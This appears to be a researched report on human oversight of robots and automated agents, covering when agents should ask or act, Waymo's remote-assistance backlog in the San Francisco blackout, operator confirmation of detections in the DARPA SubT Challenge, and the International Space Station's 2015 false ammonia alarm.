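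The example has three tasks. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. One search has a 75% chance of answering A's question, a 10% chance of answering B's and no chance of answering C's. The person is always available.

| Tasks waiting | Cost if the person answers A first | Cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

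When only A and B are in the queue, the person should answer A, the more urgent question, while B's agent searches. Once C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the person. The person should then answer B and let A's agent search, because that search will probably succeed and free the person for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can order them correctly in both.

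The wrong order makes the result less than 1% worse in the first case and about 4% worse in the second, so a simple score may still be good enough. Wang and colleagues accept that approximate rankings can be useful.

Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so one proposed alternative is a pairwise policy. The software first calculates the lowest possible loss for each task if a person handled only that task, then the extra loss for each pair of tasks if they shared one person. Suppose two agents can do nothing but wait, their delays add losses of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The task with the smaller loss goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. Adding the single-task losses and the extra losses for all pairs gives an estimate of the total future loss. In each period, the policy picks the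 plan that minimizes the immediate loss plus this estimate.

On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking and 29% lower than searching once and then asking, but both are weak baselines. A simpler version that weighed searching against asking for each task but ignored competition for the person's attention came within 1.24% of the best cost on average, so most of the gain came from deciding well when to ask. Accounting for this competition reduced cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. That benefit depends on good estimates, and the simpler version did slightly better when the software underestimated the person's availability.

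The researchers also tried the policy on large-language-model agents that had to choose suppliers for a purchase. When the person was seldom available and searching used a lot of resources, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with the simpler version. That average covers only ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%, so it could be chance, although it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts. A script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person, and nobody has reported testing the policy on robots. A robot might search by driving around an obstacle for a better view, which can fail in more ways than searching a file.

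### Withdrawing a question

If an agent finds the answer before the person gets to its question, it should withdraw the question. Otherwise the operator spends two minutes on a problem that no longer exists. For example, a robot that asks for help in a dust cloud can cancel the request if the dust clears before anyone responds.

Wang and colleagues show that letting an agent withdraw its questions can increase the number a person answers, because the agent has less to lose by asking early instead of searching first. In one of their examples, withdrawal lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The total falls because finishing the task sooner outweighs the extra attention. Counting how often a robot asks is therefore a poor way to judge how well it uses an operator's time.

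Driverless taxis already do something similar. The robotaxi company Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its cars settle the "vast majority" of their requests before a person answers (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A car may send a request as an extra precaution even when it can confidently proceed. Asking early adds little work for people as long as the cars can keep resolving their requests alone.

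### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo car sends a request, a remote assistance agent from a shared pool gives advice, and the car decides whether to follow it. The agents don't drive the cars or watch particular ones. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

That makes about 43 cars per agent, but utilisation also depends on how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how often its remote assistants step in.

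On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross and waited for approval before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

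Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Some signals had failed by noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

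The 1,593 events were stops, and one car could make several. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but that is almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The filing doesn't include how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited for replies, and both are needed to reconstruct the queue.

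The effects on other people are better documented. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Seven incidents involved Waymo cars blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A stopped car also blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

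Emergency dispatchers had to queue as well. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Every ordering rule above except first-come would put a call about a blocked ambulance ahead of a car's request to cross a junction, so the delay points to poor priorities or staffing as well as high demand. Waymo had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

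The queue doesn't explain everything, because a Waymo car was already blocking traffic near the burning substation when firefighters arrived at 2.20 pm, well before the surge. The city also says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops partly to a loss of mobile phone service, which would have cut cars off from the agents. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account that the cars behaved as designed, but nobody had planned for so many of them doing so at once.

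Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross with fewer requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a triage system for operational problems and given hotline staff more training. It also reports that the company would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. These changes address the right problems, but outsiders can't tell how well they work without request counts from a later power cut.

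California also changed its rules, and companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The state adopted the rules in April 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July.

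### One cause, hundreds of reports

The formula at the start of this section assumes that reports arrive independently. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute, so they send 8 requests a minute on average. A team that can handle 16 a minute seems sufficient, because independent requests would exceed that in fewer than one minute in 200. But if a power cut raises every car's chance to 10%, the cars send 80 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 64 a minute until so many cars are waiting that few are left to send new requests.

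Daily averages don't show such surges. If every one of Waymo's 7,000 crossings had prompted a request and each request had taken 30 seconds to answer (both are assumptions), answering them would have kept 70 agents busy for about 50 minutes. The agents could manage that over a day, but not within an hour in the early evening, on top of requests from every other city.

A shared cause also changes the rest of the queue. Requests may take longer to handle, because a junction without signals is harder to judge when traffic has jammed. Cars may stop withdrawing requests, because a car that has to wait for approval can't settle its own question. Delays can then create more requests, since a stopped car blocks others, which may need help to get round it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so operators might have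 had to free particular cars first. Ranking reports one at a time fails here too, because a car at the front of a jam may look no more urgent than the ones behind it, even though answering it can release them all.

More staff would help, and in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the safety researcher Missy Cummings says regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But no company is likely to keep ten times its usual staff on standby. It is more practical to recognise the shared cause and ask an operator about it once. An operator who confirms that a district has lost power can answer requests from hundreds of cars at once, which is roughly what marking a blackout area does.

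Spacecraft alarms need the same kind of grouping. If a module loses power, its fans, heaters and sensors may all raise alarms within seconds, and an operator who opens them in order could spend an hour on alarms caused by one broken switch. Software can group them if it has a record of which components share a power supply, much as the ISAAC database linked each component to its function and location.

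Grouping reports is risky because one wrong answer affects every robot in the group. A group may also obscure a real fault. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off during a power failure could be another symptom of the failure, or it could be detecting the fire that caused it. In San Francisco, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions where the traffic lights were out, so a car that treated those junctions as four-way stops would have been wrong. Each robot therefore needs a way to report that its case doesn't fit the group, and that report should go near the front of the queue.

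Companies can test a queue plan by simulating one event that affects every robot in an area. Doubling the usual number of requests is too easy a test, because requests rose tenfold in the example. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies rehearse them with the city when asked.

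## How much does human confirmation add?

The detector in the earlier worked example sent about 210 reports, of which only 10 identified real faults. An operator who checks each report before anyone acts can remove most of the false alarms. If a careful operator accepts 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones, about 9 real and 10 false reports get through. This raises the share of real reports from about 5% to 47%, but the operator also rejects one real report.

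Other operators would do worse. One who has learned to distrust the robot might accept only 60% of the real reports and so miss four of the ten faults. One who trusts it too much might accept half of the false reports. The table compares the operators using the same penalties as before, 1 for a wasted response and 99 for a missed fault, and does not count the operator's time.

| Who checks the reports | Real reports accepted | False reports accepted | Share real | Total loss |
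|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (act on every report) | 9.9 | 199.8 | 5% | 210 |
| Careful operator | 8.9 | 10.0 | 47% | 118 |
| Distrustful operator | 5.9 | 10.0 | 37% | 412 |
| Overtrusting operator | 8.9 | 99.9 | 8% | 208 |

The distrustful operator almost doubles the loss compared with having nobody check. At these costs, an operator who lets through 5% of false alarms must accept more than about 81% of real reports for the check to be worthwhile.

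How much confirmation adds depends heavily on the loss from a wasted response. If that loss were 10 instead of 1, acting on every report would lose about 2,008, and even the distrustful operator would reduce that to 502. Confirmation is therefore most useful before responses that lose a lot when wasted, such as sending a crew, and least useful before those that lose little, such as taking another photograph.

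### Fatigue, boredom and misplaced trust

The best evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software sends clinicians frequent reminders. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and another 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months, so the problem seems to be too many alerts at once and too many repeats, rather than alerts as such. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to reject some of the reminders.

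An operator can also miss a real fault even when there are few alerts. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If one in every 20 reports is a real fault, the operator's task falls between these two conditions, so assuming that the operator accepts 90% of real reports may be optimistic.

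Automation bias leads to the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the size of this bias. The experimenters asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, next to suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

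The AI system was simulated and its error rate was artificial, so the figures don't carry over directly to a hospital, let alone a control room. The comparison also combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separates the two by comparing how accurately people read X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 points.

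Based on the figures for the whole group, the advice does more good than harm until it is wrong in about three-quarters of cases. A report queue with 95% false alarms is well above that threshold, though an operator who saw so many would probably soon stop trusting the robot.

### Two judges, one photograph

A person's check is most useful when the person knows something the robot doesn't. Suppose a robot sends a photograph of a wall panel with a box drawn around a dark line and the label "crack". The operator has the same evidence as the software, and the box and label strongly suggest what to see. If the line is a shadow that looks like a crack, the operator will probably make the same mistake.

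Adding a second operator may not help much either. Suppose another careful operator reviews the 19 reports that the first one accepted. If the two made mistakes independently, about 8 real reports and half a false one would remain, and 94% would be real. But the ten false reports that got past the first operator are probably the most convincing ones. If the second operator accepts 80% of those, about 8 real and 8 false reports remain, so the extra review discards about one real report and raises the share of real ones only from 47% to 50%.

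A photograph may also show a damaged seal clearly without showing whether the robot identified the hatch correctly. Checking the location independently takes effort, and people tend to skip difficult checks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

### The Subterranean Challenge

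DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an unusually good test of reporting and confirmation, the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in September 2021. Teams of robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, ropes, drills and mannequins that stood in for survivors.

DARPA's *SubT Challenge Finals Rules* (2021) allowed each team one human supervisor, the only person who could direct the robots once they were on the course. A pit crew of up to four could repair robots and change batteries, but could not see the maps or the objects the robots had found. In the final Prize Round, teams had 60 minutes to find 40 objects and could submit 45 reports. A report earned a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. Teams learned within about a second whether a report had scored.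 They could correct and resubmit a rejected report, but every submission, including duplicates, counted towards the limit.

Each team had only five reports to spare, so it could not get a high score by forwarding everything its robots detected. The supervisor learned instantly whether each report was right, which made the job easier than in a real search, where finding out may take hours.

DARPA also ran a virtual competition in which software had to explore and report with no human supervisor. Each run had 20 objects and 25 reports. Because the robots and objects were simulated, the scores can't be used to work out how much the supervisors added in the caves.

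### What supervisors saw

Team MARBLE had planned for its supervisor to do very little. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), reports originally went from the robots to DARPA through a rigid process. At the team's first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong object type or location. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes the team's later interface, in which each report came with an image, a position and a confidence value. The supervisor could correct the type or position before submitting the report.

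Team CERBERUS showed each detection as a camera image with a box around the object, next to a map of everything found so far. *CERBERUS* (2022) explains that a marker turned green when DARPA accepted the report and red when it did not. The supervisor could also bypass the automatic detection and send reports straight to DARPA. In the early rounds, the supervisor used different computers for different robots. The team reduced the interface to two main programs before the final, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

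*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes another interface built for the competition. Its aims included reducing switching between applications and increasing trust in the automation. Increasing trust makes sense for navigation, where a needless takeover wastes time, but it is a worse aim for reviewing detections when most of them are false. Operators had to use the same screen for both tasks.

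CERBERUS and the Australian-led team CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 of the 40 points, and MARBLE came third with 18. CERBERUS won the tie-break and the $2 million first prize because its last successful report arrived earlier. The tie-break used the time DARPA received the report, not the time a robot first saw the object, so a slow review could in principle have lost a team the competition.

### From 278 false objects to none

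Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's JPL, published the most detailed figures on what its supervisor added. In an earlier round in 2020, its operator had failed to identify some real objects in time because they were mixed in with hundreds of false detections. The team then designed software that started out permissive, to miss as little as possible, and filtered out false alarms in stages. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a later account of the system, lists the operator's cognitive load as a design constraint alongside computing power and network bandwidth.

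In the system described in *Early Recall, Late Precision* (Lei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a neural network on each robot flagged possible objects, and a colour filter discarded those with the wrong colouring. The robot combined sightings of the same object and sent only those objects it had seen more than once. A computer at the base station then merged reports that lay close together. The table shows the results from a 30-minute preliminary run, for three robots and the types of object that ordinary cameras can detect.

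| Stage | Real objects | False objects | Estimated time to review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on the robots | 9 | 278 | 19 hours |
| Reports sent by the robots | 9 | 99 | 35 minutes |
| Merged reports at the base station | 9 | 48 | 7.5 minutes |
| Operator's submissions | 8 | 0 | – |

The review times assume 7.5 seconds for each image or report, but nobody timed the actual reviews. There are many more images than objects because a robot may photograph the same backpack 50 times.

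In the Prize Round, the operator saw 4 real and 48 false objects and accepted only the 4 real ones. Over the two runs, the operator accepted 12 of 13 real objects and none of 96 false ones, which is better than the careful operator in the example did. With only 13 real objects, though, the true acceptance rate for real objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. The task was also fairly easy because the operator knew in advance what every type of object looked like, whereas a controller looking for unfamiliar damage on a spacecraft would not know what the damage looked like.

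The operator's one mistake was to reject a backpack that a robot had seen from far away in a dark area. Lei and colleagues suggest that the operator may not have been trying as hard in a preliminary round.

It is less clear that the operator raised the team's score. The preliminary run allowed 25 reports, and the software ranked all nine real objects among the first items on the operator's screen. If all nine were in the top 25 and their estimated locations were accurate enough, the software could have submitted the top 25 by itself and scored nine points, one more than the operator. It would also have submitted 16 false reports, which carried no penalty under DARPA's rules. In a mine rescue, however, each false report could send people into danger needlessly.

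CoSTAR still finished fifth in the Prize Round, with 13 points, because its robots struggled to explore the course, and even a perfect reviewer can confirm only objects that a robot has seen.

### Sixteen missions with people and robots

A supervisor in these missions also directs the robots, which may matter more than checking their reports. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examines 16 missions with CSIRO's robots, including four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. The human-robot team correctly reported 16 of the 44 objects in the caves. Robots detected 14 of these, and an operator found the other two by inspecting the map.

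The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison on an outdoor course in Brisbane. Each lasted 30 minutes and involved 16 objects and usually three robots. Two expert operators each completed three pairs of missions. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could direct the robots or drive them remotely. In the second, the robots decided where to go.

The paper calls these missions fully autonomous, but the operator still had to confirm every report in the second one because the detectors produced so many false alarms. The experiment therefore shows what people add by directing robots, but not what they add by confirming reports.

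| Course and operator | Objects found with direction | Objects found without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator classified after time ran out. Either way, most of the gain came from one pair of missions. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage on the second course, and without direction the robots left much of the area beyond it unexplored. In the matching mission, the operator got them through the passage. In half the pairs, directing the robots did not change the number of objects found.

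The directed robots covered 11% more ground, about 17,700 square metres compared with 15,900 without direction. They also found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. Safety events, such as a robot falling into a ditch or pulling on a fence, happened twice with direction and three times without, which is far too few to show that direction made the robots safer. Safety staff with an emergency stop also followed every robot, a protection that few real rescue missions would have.

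Direction slowed the handling of reports:

| Average delay | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| From the robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Together these delays come to almost three and a half minutes with direction, about twice as long as without it. 43 seconds into the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin that represented a survivor. The operator did not open the report until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and submitted it nearly three minutes later. This delay was reasonable under the rules, since a survivor and a rope were each worth one point. In a real rescue it would be a serious failure, and moving the report to the front of the queue as urgent could have prevented it.

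Some of the difference may come from the experiment's design. The directed mission always came first, so the operator had already seen the course and the objects before the second one. In the missions without direction, operators couldn't correct a wrong type or location, which saved time. Nobody had told them to submit reports as fast as possible.

Competition for the operator's attention is still a likely cause. Operators found the directed missions significantly more demanding, although they drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. One said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". Watching the robots could be distracting too. One operator admitted to being late submitting some reports during a mission without direction because the robots were doing "cool things".

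People helped most when they could see something the robots' planning software missed. They sent robots to promising areas, set waypoints beyond narrow gaps and kept robots away from terrain where they were likely to fall. But in an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the software took over, rolled robots and damaged their hardware. After watching the robots work alone, both operators expected to rely on them more, and one said the experience would be useful for training newcomers.

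This suggests that operators should review reports by default and take over the driving only when a robot is stuck or in danger. That would suit CSIRO's experts, who had each led about 50 missions, but beginners might not recognise when to step in. One of the operators asked for an alert system to point out robots in trouble, and Jiang and colleagues later built roughly that at CSIRO.

### Better confirmation

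A confidence value lets an operator start with the reports most likely to be real. For each sighting, CoSTAR's software multiplied the neural network's confidence by scores for how well the object's colour and size matched. It averaged the results, lowered the scores of objects with few sightings and sorted the list. Suppose a similar system divided the 210 reports into 30 likely ones, containing 8 real faults, and 180 unlikely ones, containing 2. An operator with time for only 30 reports could review 8 of the 10 real faults. But the unlikely reports would each still have a 1.1% chance of being real, just above the 1% threshold for reporting, so the software shouldn't delete them.

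Confidence values are less reliable for reducing automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A designer should therefore use confidence mainly to sort the queue, and not expect a "60%" beside a photograph to make the operator examine it more carefully.

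Independent evidence is more promising. CSIRO's operators found objects on the map that the detectors had missed, and one noticed an object in a camera frame that the software had not flagged. Operators could also use the raw camera feed, older pictures of the same place and readings from a different sensor, and could judge a picture before they see the robot's label. Judging first probably helps, but the X-ray readers also made their own diagnosis first, and some still switched to a wrong answer afterwards.

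The robot can also gather the independent evidence itself. In the earlier example, re-inspection with a second sensor cut the 210 reports to about 14, of which 10 were real. If people act on all 14 without review, the total loss is about 24. If the careful operator reviews them first, he or she rejects nearly all the remaining false alarms but also one more real fault, which raises the loss to about 117. A review at this stage is worthwhile only if the loss from a wasted response is more than about a quarter of the loss from a missed fault. With 14 reports instead of 210, though, the operator could spend 15 times as long on each and might well reject fewer real ones.

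Readback comes from radio communication, where a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch a mistake. Similarly, after an operator approves a repair, a robot could reply that it is about to close valve B in the second module. This can catch a wrong location or a misunderstood command, much as MARBLE's supervisor caught wrong positions by checking them before submission. But readback won't catch a mistake that the robot and operator share, such as taking a shadow for a crack. It also takes time and becomes a habit if operators have to do it for every report, so it makes most sense before actions that are hard to undo. Readback may help with robots, but there is much less evidence for it than for sending fewer reports.

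CoSTAR's filters removed 230 of the 278 false objects before the operator saw them, without losing any of the nine real ones. CSIRO's robots also tracked each object's position, so they could keep a low detection threshold without sending the operator dozens of reports about the same object. Repeated reminders were also among those the clinicians ignored most. Merging repeats is probably the safest way to shorten a queue, because the operator still sees every suspected fault once.

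Filtering by appearance is riskier because it could discard a kind of damage that nobody had thought to describe, and nobody would notice if the report never reached a person. CoSTAR's filters worked partly because the team knew the colour and size of every object in advance. A control room can check for missed damage by having someone review a random sample of the discarded detections. It can also check its operators by mixing a few known faults into the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons. That would give it measured acceptance rates to replace the 90% and 5% in the example.

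## When should a machine act before anyone confirms?

Some hazards get worse while someone checks a report. CSIRO's operators took minutes, on average, to deal with a report. A cabin fire or a car closing on a pedestrian may leave much less time, so designers have to decide in advance what a machine may do before anyone replies.

The best argument for requiring approval first is that people often know things the machine's sensors can't pick up. Software may detect falling pressure in a module but have no data showing that an astronaut is venting an experiment on purpose, or that someone is still working in the module it is about to seal. Approval also puts a particular person's judgement behind the action. Without it, whoever set the limits has in effect made the decision, perhaps years earlier and with a different situation in mind. Some mistakes, such as wrongly venting coolant into space,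 also can't be undone.

The main argument for acting at once is speed. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) compares the International Space Station with Orion, NASA's much smaller capsule for trips to the Moon. A loss of air that would take six and a half hours to reach the evacuation level on the station would take less than ten minutes on Orion. People may also be out of reach. NASA writes the station's emergency procedures assuming that the crew may have no contact with Earth when the alarm sounds. Even a person who answers may be wrong, like the distrustful operator in the earlier example.

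### The act-first condition

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm avoided by not waiting, and C the cost of acting when nothing is wrong. Acting first is better on average when

pH > (1 − p)C.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hazard is real, and acting now instead of waiting would avoid 1,000 units of harm if it is. The expected harm avoided by acting now is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. If needless action would cause 20 units of harm, the expected harm from acting needlessly is 0.95 × 20 = 19 units, and the machine should act. If needless action would cause 200 units, the expected harm is 190, and the machine should wait. The two sides balance when needless action would cause about 53 units of harm.

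The condition is equivalent to p > C/(C + H), which resembles the rule for sending a report, except that H here covers only the harm that happens during the wait. If a fault could destroy a module next month but will do no damage before a person can respond, H is close to zero and the machine should wait for that person, however certain it is.

H therefore depends on how quickly people answer. Suppose a real hazard does 50 units of harm a minute, p is still 5%, and a needless action does 200 units. Acting first then does less expected harm than waiting if the wait exceeds 76 minutes. The same robot should defer to an operator who replies in ten minutes but act alone if the operator is asleep until morning.

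The condition assumes that the action works and that the person would make the right decision after the wait. If operators sometimes reject real hazards, the case for acting first is stronger.

A middle option is for the machine to act unless someone vetoes it. Suppose the machine announces its plan and pauses briefly, so that a real hazard does 200 units of harm, instead of 1,000, before the machine acts. The table gives the average loss under each arrangement when p is 5%, assuming nobody vetoes a response to a real hazard.

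| Arrangement | Needless action costs 20 | Needless action costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | 50 | 50 |
| Act, then report | 19 | 190 |
| Act unless vetoed, operator stops 80% of needless actions | 14 | 48 |
| Act unless vetoed, operator stops 20% of needless actions | 25 | 162 |

When the operator is attentive, the veto does best in both columns, although it barely beats approval first in the second. When the operator is inattentive, the veto does worse than acting at once if needless action has minor consequences, and much worse than approval first if the consequences are serious.

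### Reversibility and automatic safing

C includes whatever it takes to undo a needless action. A fan that was stopped needlessly can be restarted with a command, so C is small. If an action can't be undone, C includes everything the vehicle would lose for the rest of the mission. With H at 1,000, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the action is needed is above about 2% if C is 20, or above about 83% if C is 5,000.

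A reversible action can also give people time to decide on an irreversible one. Suppose that sealing off a module cuts the harm from further waiting from 1,000 units to 100, and that the irreversible next step would do 200 units of harm if it were needless. The probability that the step is needed must then be at least 67%, up from 17%, for the machine to take it without approval. The machine can therefore seal the module on its own and leave the next step to people, who now have time to look at the evidence.

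Automatic safing on the space station mostly follows this pattern. Tobias and McMillan describe the software's response to each kind of emergency. If the cabin is losing air quickly, the software closes every valve that leads overboard, stops the fans and shuts off incoming gas so the crew can measure the leak. It also switches off equipment that low pressure could damage. In a fire, it stops the fans and the oxygen generators to starve the flames, and cuts power to an equipment rack if the alarm came from inside it. For a toxic release, it stops the fans between modules and turns off some systems to protect them from contamination. Crews or controllers can reverse nearly all of these actions later.

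Astronauts, not the software, fight the fire or look for the hole. They can also trigger the same automatic responses if they smell smoke before a detector goes off.

### The false ammonia alarm of January 2015

The station's best-documented false alarm tested this division of labour. Water circulating inside the US half of the station collects heat from the equipment and passes it to ammonia in pipes outside. Metal separates the two liquids in the heat exchangers. The ammonia is at much higher pressure, so a crack in the metal could let it into the water and from there into the cabin. Tobias and McMillan call this the least likely but potentially most severe emergency that crews prepare for. The station has no adequate way to remove ammonia from its air, so a real leak would at least put the US half out of use. NASA added automatic detection in 2012.

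On 14 January 2015, a red alarm for a toxic atmosphere on the International Space Station appeared in Mission Control in Houston at 2:49 am, according to NASA (2018). (NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) says 3:58 am, but other accounts written that day fit the earlier time better.) A reading from the accumulator in one of the water loops, a small tank that absorbs changes in volume, triggered the alarm. The reported level had jumped by 15 percentage points to about 55%, high enough to suggest that ammonia was entering the loop. Two seconds later, three cards in the computer that relayed the reading failed their self-tests, so controllers could no longer see the level. *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) takes these details from the notes of the engineers who investigated.

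The software immediately stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew responded almost as automatically, because astronauts memorise the procedure. In a logbook published by ESA, astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti describes grabbing an oxygen mask and heading for the Russian half of the station, which has no ammonia. The crew checked that nobody was left behind and closed the hatch.

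A few minutes later, controllers in Houston called it a false alarm. They had found no other signs of a leak, and the evidence pointed to a computer fault. The crew went back and began putting the emergency equipment away. Then Houston called again and told them to carry out the emergency response, because cabin pressure was rising slightly. Mike Suffredini, who managed the station programme, told reporters that it "looked like a no-kidding pressure increase", according to CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015).

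All six people on board gathered in the Russian half, where they measured the air and found no ammonia. Controllers shut down the pump in the suspect ammonia loop and lowered the loop's pressure by venting nitrogen, but kept the ammonia on board. A NASA statement, *Station Managers Allow Crew Back In U.S. Segment*, attributes the shutdown of the loop to protection software, but later, more detailed accounts describe a protocol that people started.

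The engineers then worked out that the original reading made no physical sense, as *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) explains. An instant jump in the accumulator's level would mean a large leak, but a large leak would have filled the accumulator completely, and the reading had stopped just past halfway. A real change in level also changes the pressure in the loop, but the pressure had not jumped at the same moment. Controllers restarted the water loop to get more data and switched the faulty computer off and on again, after which the accumulator reading was normal.

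The rise in cabin pressure still needed explaining, since it had seemed to confirm the first alarm and had persuaded them to evacuate the crew a second time. Harding reports that the engineers attributed it to the response to that first false alarm. The software had shut off the ventilation, equipment was powering down, and the crew's masks, which leak some of their bottled oxygen into the cabin, may have added to the effect. A system that acts before anyone confirms should therefore record how its own actions are likely to affect each sensor's readings, so that people don't count the side effects as a second, independent warning.

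A direct measurement would have settled the question much sooner. The only instrument that could remotely measure ammonia in the US half was unplugged, and the astronauts who could have plugged it in were behind a closed hatch. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) uses the alarm as the scenario for a design in which a robot takes that measurement.

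Two astronauts in respirators went in to sample the air at about 2:06 pm Houston time, more than 11 hours after the first alarm, and found no ammonia. NASA's 2018 account gives the interval as nine hours.

### What the false alarm cost

Nobody was hurt, but the day's planned work was lost. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for 16 January shows that half the power loads in three modules were still off two days later. Cristoforetti and others couldn't use their sleeping quarters on the first night because the ventilation there was still off. The alarm would also have ruined a cell biology experiment if Cristoforetti hadn't finished it the day before.

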